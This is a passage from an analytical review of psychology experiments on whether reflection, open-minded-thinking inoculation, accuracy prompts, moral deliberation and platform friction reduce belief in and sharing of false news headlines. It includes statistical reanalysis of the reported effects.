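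Much of the apparent improvement could be suspicion. Since *z*(*F*) = −*d'*/2 − *c*, the estimated changes in *d'* and *c* together lower *z*(*F*), the measure of belief in false headlines, by 0.035 + 0.08 = 0.115. About 70 per cent of that comes from the stricter threshold. It also lowered acceptance of true headlines, from about 52 to 50 per cent, although that change was well within what chance could produce.

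The exercise may have improved discrimination a little, but probably by less than a six-second deadline reduced it in the experiment by Sultan and colleagues (0.26). The comparison is rough because the headlines and participants differed.

Even the lower acceptance of false headlines is uncertain. When the researchers excluded 123 self-described Independents, the effect stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. They had also excluded 59 people whose answers in the exercises made no sense, but the group without an exercise had no such check. Removing careless people from only some groups can make an exercise look useful. But the planning group had the same check and still accepted about as many false headlines as the group without an exercise, so the exclusions are probably not the main reason for the lower acceptance.

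It is also doubtful that the exercise made people more reflective. Ludwig and Sommer checked whether it had worked by asking how decided and committed people felt about their personal problem or goal. People who had planned how to pursue a chosen goal felt more decided than people who were still considering what to do, but this is to be expected and is weak evidence of how they read headlines. Everyone also took a version of the CRT after the headlines, and the people who had weighed pros and cons did not score reliably higher than those with no exercise (*p* = 0.323). The effect could have worn off by then, or it may never have been large.

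The researchers suggest several other reasons for the result. Effects of mindsets on judgement are generally small, and an exercise about the news itself might work better. They did not pay participants for accuracy, so some may have cared more about supporting their party. Weighing pros and cons might also make some people more open-minded and others better at rationalising, and the two effects could cancel out.

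People with higher CRT scores were again better at telling true headlines from false ones, but mainly if they were Democrats. Each additional correct answer on the test was associated with an increase in *d'* of about 0.16 among Democrats and only 0.01 among Republicans. The coherence account could explain this if the two groups started with different beliefs about the events in the headlines, but the researchers did not measure those beliefs.

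### Finding reasons for and against

In the first of two experiments in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), 128 people with an average age of 21 read six headlines, three of them true. The researchers controlled the direction of people's thinking by having some list reasons why each headline might be true and others list reasons why it might be false. Within each group, half had to find two reasons per headline and half had to find six. Everyone then rated each headline's credibility on a nine-point scale.

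The researchers wanted to know whether people treat the ease of finding reasons for a claim as evidence for it. Someone who struggles to think of six reasons may conclude that the claim has little support, even though she has found more reasons than someone who stopped at two. In earlier research on other kinds of judgement, people were sometimes less convinced after listing more reasons.

With these headlines, the number of reasons people had to list made no reliable difference to credibility ratings (*p* = 0.62), although those who had to list six took a median of 33 minutes over the experiment and those who had to list two took 18. Listing reasons for a headline instead of against it raised its credibility rating by about 1.4 points in the statistical model. The simple averages were 4.92 with reasons for and 3.65 with reasons against.

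Longer lists had no effect, perhaps because participants already found it hard to think of two reasons. The median difficulty rating was 6.83 out of 9 for two reasons and 8.00 for six. The extra reasons may also have made people more convinced while the extra difficulty made them less so, so that the two effects cancelled out.

Whether people argued for or against a headline had a clearer effect on their ratings, but it may not have changed their minds. People who have just listed reasons why a story might be true may feel they ought to rate it highly, a problem the researchers recognise. Because nobody rated the headlines without listing reasons, it is also unclear whether arguing for a headline raised its credibility, arguing against it lowered it, or both.

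The task did not measurably change how well people told true headlines from false ones (*p* = 0.22). But the researchers had deliberately chosen headlines that another group found neither clearly believable nor clearly unbelievable, and on average participants did not rate the true ones reliably higher than the false ones. As with the difficult trivia statements, more thought won't help readers who know nothing relevant.

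In the second experiment, all 135 participants listed reasons why the headlines might be true, and half had only 20 seconds per reason. That gave them 40 seconds for two reasons or two minutes for six, after at least 30 seconds to read the headline. The limit had no reliable effect on credibility ratings (*p* = 0.14), although the margin of error allows a drop of up to a point. Participants under the limit felt they had less time, but they still had several times as long as people in the experiments with six- or seven-second deadlines. The limit also applied to writing the reasons, not to rating the headlines, so this result is weak evidence about fast judgements.

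The first experiment suggests a practical difficulty with trying to improve judgement by encouraging thought. The instruction "think carefully" does not specify whether to look for reasons a story is true or reasons it is false. A reader who likes a story and uses the extra time to find reasons why it could be true may become more convinced of it, whether or not it is true.

### Teaching people to question their own view

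Mikey Biddlestone and his colleagues tried to influence the direction of people's thinking by encouraging actively open-minded thinking, which means looking for evidence against one's own opinion and being willing to revise it. They presented the idea in *Teach a Person to Think* (Biddlestone, Maertens and colleagues, 2023) and published two studies of it in 2025.

They wrote their message as a psychological inoculation. According to the American Psychological Association (APA), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, an inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them and then refutes the misleading claim or exposes the technique. Biddlestone's message warned that some online producers exploit people's confidence in the opinions they already hold. It then described five mistakes:

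- being too confident;
- not considering alternatives;
- thinking you understand your position until someone asks you to explain it;
- looking only for evidence on your own side;
- treating all evidence as support for your view.

It also cited a survey in which 80 per cent of people agreed that they should look for more information on both sides, and ended with the advice "don't believe everything you think".

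Dolan (2025), in *A simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation*, describes the two studies. The first had 462 Americans recruited through Reddit, and its control group read no message. People who read the message were better at telling true headlines from false ones and expressed less belief in several kinds of conspiracy theory. The second had 464 people recruited through Prolific, and its control group sorted words. The message again improved judgements of headlines, but its direct effect on conspiracy beliefs was smaller. In both studies, people who read the message scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking.

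These results are more encouraging than those for a plain instruction to use reason, but Dolan gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much more. In the title of the 2025 paper, the researchers describe the improvement in discernment as indirect, a qualification that was missing from the title in 2023. An indirect effect is one that passes through another measure, here the score for open-minded thinking. In a simple statistical model,

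$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + a \times b$$

where *a* is how much the message raises the score, and *b* is how much better people with a higher score judge headlines, after accounting for the message. Suppose that the message raises the score by 0.3 standard deviations, and that people who score one standard deviation higher are 0.4 standard deviations better at judging headlines. The indirect effect is then 0.12.

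The researchers randomly assigned people to read the message, so *a* measures a causal effect on their questionnaire answers. But *b* is a correlation, because open-mindedness was not randomly assigned. If half of that correlation arises because open-minded people are better educated or follow the news more closely, the true indirect effect in the example is 0.06. *a* may also exaggerate the change in thinking, because people filled in the questionnaire after reading a message that told them which attitudes were desirable. *Improving Misinformation Discernment through Training In Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Overconfidence Reduction* (Mendonça and Gonçalves-Sá, 2026) says that causal evidence for the role of open-minded thinking is still lacking, and proposes an experiment to provide it.

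The message also combined several things that could each have an effect alone. It reported a social norm, warned people about manipulation and explained how to avoid mistakes. Neither control group read a warning about misinformation, so the message might have worked just by alerting people to the problem. It would be useful to compare one group given the warning without the five mistakes and another given the five mistakes without the warning. Dolan writes that the message did not make people more sceptical in general. If *d'* and *c* confirm this, the message's effect would differ from the one Ludwig and Sommer found.

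The studies also suggest that reflection and open-mindedness are different. Dolan reports that the message also raised CRT scores, but people with higher CRT scores were not consistently better at judging news or less inclined to believe conspiracy theories. A person can be good at checking an argument without looking for one that contradicts her own view. *Fighting fire with fire* likewise describes prompts to reflect as having effects on conspiracy beliefs that are limited or dependent on context.

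Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues tested lessons on recognising manipulation techniques and prompts to consider accuracy in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. Neither the lessons nor the prompts alone improved people's ability to tell true from false, but the combination did. A likely explanation is that the lessons taught people what to look for and the prompts made them look. If so, a prompt alone should be most useful to people who already know how to recognise a false story.

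## Prompts to stop and think before sharing

People sometimes share stories they would call false if asked, so believing a story and sharing it are different outcomes. Effron, Qiu and Shulman (2026), in *Moral Deliberation Reduces People's Intentions to Share Headlines*, reanalysed a survey in which British social media users judged invented political headlines and then said whether they would share them. According to the supplemental information, users recognised a headline as false 5,041 times, and in 884 of those cases (17.5 per cent) they would still consider sharing it, which includes answers of "maybe".

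Some people may share a false story because they never ask themselves whether it is true. Pfänder and Altay found that people rate true news well above false news when asked about accuracy. When researchers ask only about sharing, the difference can almost vanish. If inattention is the reason, a prompt to stop and think could help people use their existing ability to tell true news from false. It should do much less for someone who knows that a story is false and wants to share it anyway.

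### Explaining before sharing

Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, showed 501 Americans 12 true and 12 false political headlines and asked them to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each one. About half the participants first had to write down how they knew the headline was true or false.

Participants who only rated the headlines were about as willing to share false ones (2.11) as true ones (2.17). Those who also wrote explanations were less willing to share false headlines (1.79) and about as willing to share true ones (2.20). Among participants who didn't write explanations, 57 per cent said they were likely to share at least one false headline, compared with 39 per cent of those who did.

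Participants had rated half of the headlines for interest a few minutes earlier. Writing an explanation lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.42 points if they were new but by only 0.22 if they were repeated. Fazio suggests that the repeated headlines seemed truer, so explaining did less to undermine belief in them. The experiment didn't measure belief, but the idea fits Calvillo and Smelter's finding that when people judged the truth of headlines on first seeing them, repetition made false ones seem hardly any truer.

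Fazio suggests three ways explaining might work: it makes people consult what they know, it slows them down, and it reminds them that accuracy matters. The comparison condition did none of these things, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People may also have wanted to be consistent, since it would be awkward to write that a story is false and then offer to share it.

### One question about accuracy

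Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) tested a much lighter prompt during the COVID-19 pandemic. They asked some participants whether a single headline unrelated to the virus was accurate, then asked everyone how likely they would be to share 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus. The gap between willingness to share true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.05 without it. The researchers described this as nearly tripling discernment, although both gaps are small.

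*How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan to recruit more people if the first round failed. Among the first 701 participants, the prompt had no detectable effect on the gap (*p* = 0.67). After 882 more people were added, the prompt had a small effect across all 1,583 participants (*p* = 0.017). The gap was 0.14 standard deviations among prompted participants and 0.10 among the others.

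The researchers did not correct for testing the data twice. Two tests at the usual 0.05 threshold give a false positive about 8 per cent of the time when there is no real effect, and a threshold of roughly 0.03 for each test would lower that to 5 per cent. The main result passes the stricter threshold, but a simpler comparison of participants' average scores (*p* = 0.044) does not. In a Bayesian version of the simpler comparison, the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt works as if it doesn't.

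The prompt also affected different types of headline in the two experiments. In the original, it made people more willing to share true headlines, although the preregistered prediction was that it would reduce sharing of false ones. In the replication, it lowered willingness to share false headlines from 3.04 to 2.89 out of 6 and had no reliable effect on true ones.

Larger datasets leave little doubt that accuracy prompts have some effect on what people say they would share. In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined all 20 relevant experiments their group had completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Eleven of the experiments were unpublished, so the estimate doesn't depend on which results reached a journal. Prompts lowered average willingness to share false headlines by about a tenth, from 0.341 to 0.309 on a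 scale from 0 to 1, and did not reliably change it for true ones (0.396 and 0.404).

Martel, Rathje and colleagues, a group of critics and supporters of the method, later analysed 21 experiments together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. Prompts improved the quality of sharing in all 70 of their statistical models.

Other methods seem to work better. Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing*, compared several in one project. Warning labels and media literacy tips improved sharing substantially, messages about social norms helped modestly, and accuracy prompts brought "only subtle benefits". Pennycook and Rand had counted media literacy tips as accuracy prompts, so their average may overstate the effect of plain reminders. But in their data, the single question about one headline lowered willingness to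 share false news by about 8 per cent.

### Thinking longer or weighing accuracy more

An accuracy prompt could work by making people think longer about each headline, or by making them give accuracy more weight in whatever thinking they do. In the drift-diffusion model, longer thinking would appear as a greater distance between the boundaries (*a*). More weight on accuracy would make the drift rate towards or away from sharing (*v*) depend more on whether the headline is true.

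In *Thinking more or thinking differently?*, Lin, Pennycook and Rand (2023) fitted the drift-diffusion model to the choices and response times of 5,633 people from six experiments. According to the summary of the result in *Using drift-diffusion models to understand misinformation sharing behavior* (Lin, Bear and colleagues, 2022), prompts did not make people deliberate more, but they increased the influence of a headline's truth on the drift rate.

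The choices alone point the same way. For someone who starts midway between the boundaries, the formula for accuracy given earlier also gives the probability of sharing, *P*, and it can be rearranged as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = va$$

Most people are inclined not to share, so *v* is negative for both true and false headlines. Greater caution, meaning a larger *a*, would therefore reduce sharing of both. The table shows what would happen if a prompt's only effect were to move the boundaries 20 per cent further apart, using Pennycook and Rand's average ratings as probabilities.

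| | False headlines shared | True headlines shared |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 34.1% | 39.6% |
| More caution only (calculated) | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| After a prompt (observed) | 30.9% | 40.4% |

More caution could explain the fall in sharing of false headlines, but it would also have reduced sharing of true ones. To reproduce the observed figures with *a* unchanged, the difference in *v* between true and false headlines has to grow by about three-quarters, and general reluctance to share has to increase slightly. This is only a rough check, because a rating isn't a probability and people may not start midway between sharing and not sharing.

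Lin and his co-authors' result suggests that accuracy prompts don't make people think for longer, but longer thinking could still be useful. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues applied the model to other data on sharing and found that people had an initial pull towards sharing misleading news, which deliberation curbed. An initial pull like this matters less as a person gathers more evidence, so extra caution could help when the first impulse is to share.

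Gollwitzer and colleagues found that media literacy tips helped people process the content of the news better and made them more cautious before deciding. Warning labels shifted people's starting point towards sharing better news. Both interventions were more effective than accuracy prompts. The tips give people a way to check a story, and the labels give them a verdict on it.

Rewards, like accuracy prompts, can change what people attend to. In six experiments with 951 participants, *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* tested social rewards and punishments that depended on whether a post was true. With these incentives, people shared a larger proportion of true posts relative to false ones. According to drift-diffusion modelling, this was because they gave more weight to relevant evidence.

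Extra thought may help the most biased people least. *Thinking in Vain*, which pools reasoning experiments with 2,428 participants, found that highly biased people corrected few additional errors by thinking longer. It attributes this to the tempting answer also biasing the evidence they gather. The tasks involved stereotypes and statistics, so the finding may not apply to news.

### Reasons why sharing would be wrong

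Even people who give full weight to accuracy may share a story they know is false because it is funny or embarrasses the other party. In five experiments with 2,509 British and American social media users, Effron and colleagues therefore asked people to list reasons why sharing a headline would be ethical or unethical. This moral deliberation lowered intentions to share fake news, even when the news was labelled as false.

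In one of the experiments, researchers asked 311 British participants to deliberate about morality, deliberate about something else, or not deliberate, and showed them false headlines. Participants who deliberated about morality gave sharing ratings 0.54 points lower than those who deliberated about something else (*p* = 0.004) and 0.62 points lower than those who did not deliberate (*p* = 0.001). Non-moral deliberation was no better than none, though the margin of error of about 0.35 points does not rule out a modest benefit.

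Moral deliberation might reduce sharing simply by reminding people of ethics. In an experiment with 861 Americans, researchers therefore included a group who received a reminder about morality but did not have to deliberate. Everyone saw false headlines about COVID-19, each marked as disputed by fact-checkers. For headlines that suited the reader's politics, moral deliberation lowered sharing ratings by 0.53 points compared with no moral prompt and by 0.35 compared with the reminder, so the reminder alone could account for about a third of the effect. For headlines that went against the reader's politics, deliberation was not reliably better than the reminder.

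A third experiment, with 634 Americans, also included real news. The coefficients in the supplemental information imply that moral deliberation lowered sharing ratings for fake headlines by 0.52 points and raised them for real ones by 0.36, compared with non-moral deliberation. Participants then judged a second set of headlines without a prompt. Ratings for fake headlines were still 0.40 points lower, but the increase for real ones shrank to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant.

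These results suggest that what people think about matters more than how much they think. Effron and colleagues had two groups deliberate, and only the group deliberating about morality was less willing to share false news than people who had no such task. Fazio's participants thought about truth, which is also relevant to deciding whether to share. But someone who has already seen a fact-checker's label learns little by working out again that the story is false, whereas a reason not to spread falsehoods could still change whether they share it.

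A weakness of the moral task is that people who have just listed reasons why sharing a false story would be unethical can easily guess which answer looks good. The lasting effect on the second set of headlines doesn't remove this problem, because participants were still in the same experiment. In another of the experiments, CRT scores made no detectable difference to the effect, so there is no sign that it depends on how reflective a person is.

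### Delays and friction on platforms

Designers use the word "friction" for anything that makes an action slightly harder, such as a confirmation screen. Fazio recommends that platforms build pauses into sharing and gives the example of Instagram, which asks users whether they are sure before they post a bullying comment. But the explanation task adds a lot of friction, and few users would write a sentence about every story they share.

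None of these experiments tested a countdown on the share button, which would be easier to introduce. A countdown would give people time but no instructions for using it, and enforced delays of ten and twenty seconds did not improve answers to Isler and Yilmaz's reasoning problems. The Konstanz phone study doesn't show whether a countdown would work either, because it shortened reading time instead of delaying sharing.

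A delay could still reduce sharing by making it tedious. Suppose users give up on one share in ten while waiting, whether the story is true or false. If 50 of every 1,000 stories they try to share are false, the delay would stop 5 false shares and 95 true ones. A platform might accept losing those true shares during an emergency, but users would be no better at choosing what to share.

*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested messages that appeared when people were about to share. Among participants who had initially chosen to share a piece of disinformation, 66 per cent still did so after a message meant to distract them from their emotions, 70 per cent after one that encouraged them to take another perspective, and 78 per cent after an existing type of nudge. Some would probably have changed their minds just on being asked again, so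 the falls from 100 per cent overstate the messages' effect.

Field trials avoid the problem of hypothetical answers. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 33 million American Facebook users, in which a team at Meta replaced a few ordinary adverts with reminders to think about accuracy. Among users who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the proportion who did so again in the hour after the first reminder fell by 2.6 per cent. The reminders had no detectable effect over the full three weeks, in which users saw about three each.

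On Twitter, an academic team showed users about three reminders a day for 8 to 22 days. Active users who had recently shared dubious content posted 3.7 per cent less of it, or an estimated 6.3 per cent less if they received a reminder. Users who had not shared any recently did not change. The effect showed no sign of fading, perhaps because the team rotated 50 videos, although the APA warns that nudges seem to become less effective with repetition.

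Small reductions in sharing can add up as a story spreads. If each share leads on average to *R* more, and *R* is below 1, a story started by one person collects an average of 1/(1 − *R*) shares in total. With *R* = 0.9, the total is 10. If everyone who sees the story becomes 2.6 per cent less likely to share it, *R* falls to about 0.877 and the total to 8.1, a drop of nearly a fifth. This calculation assumes that everyone has a reminder fresh in mind whenever they decide whether to share, and the three-week Facebook result suggests that an occasional advert cannot achieve this.

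Results also vary with the setting. *Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* reports an experiment on Facebook Messenger in which accuracy nudges reduced misinformation sharing by 4.9 per cent and warning flags had no effect. Gollwitzer and colleagues found the opposite ranking. A platform would therefore have to test its own prompts on its own users.

These trials measured real behaviour, but users could scroll past the adverts without pausing. Lin, Garro and their co-authors suggest that pop-ups might work better because they are harder to ignore. A pop-up asking whether a story is accurate would delay the user and draw attention to accuracy. To find out whether the delay helps, a platform would need to give some users a pop-up that takes just as long to dismiss but doesn't mention accuracy.
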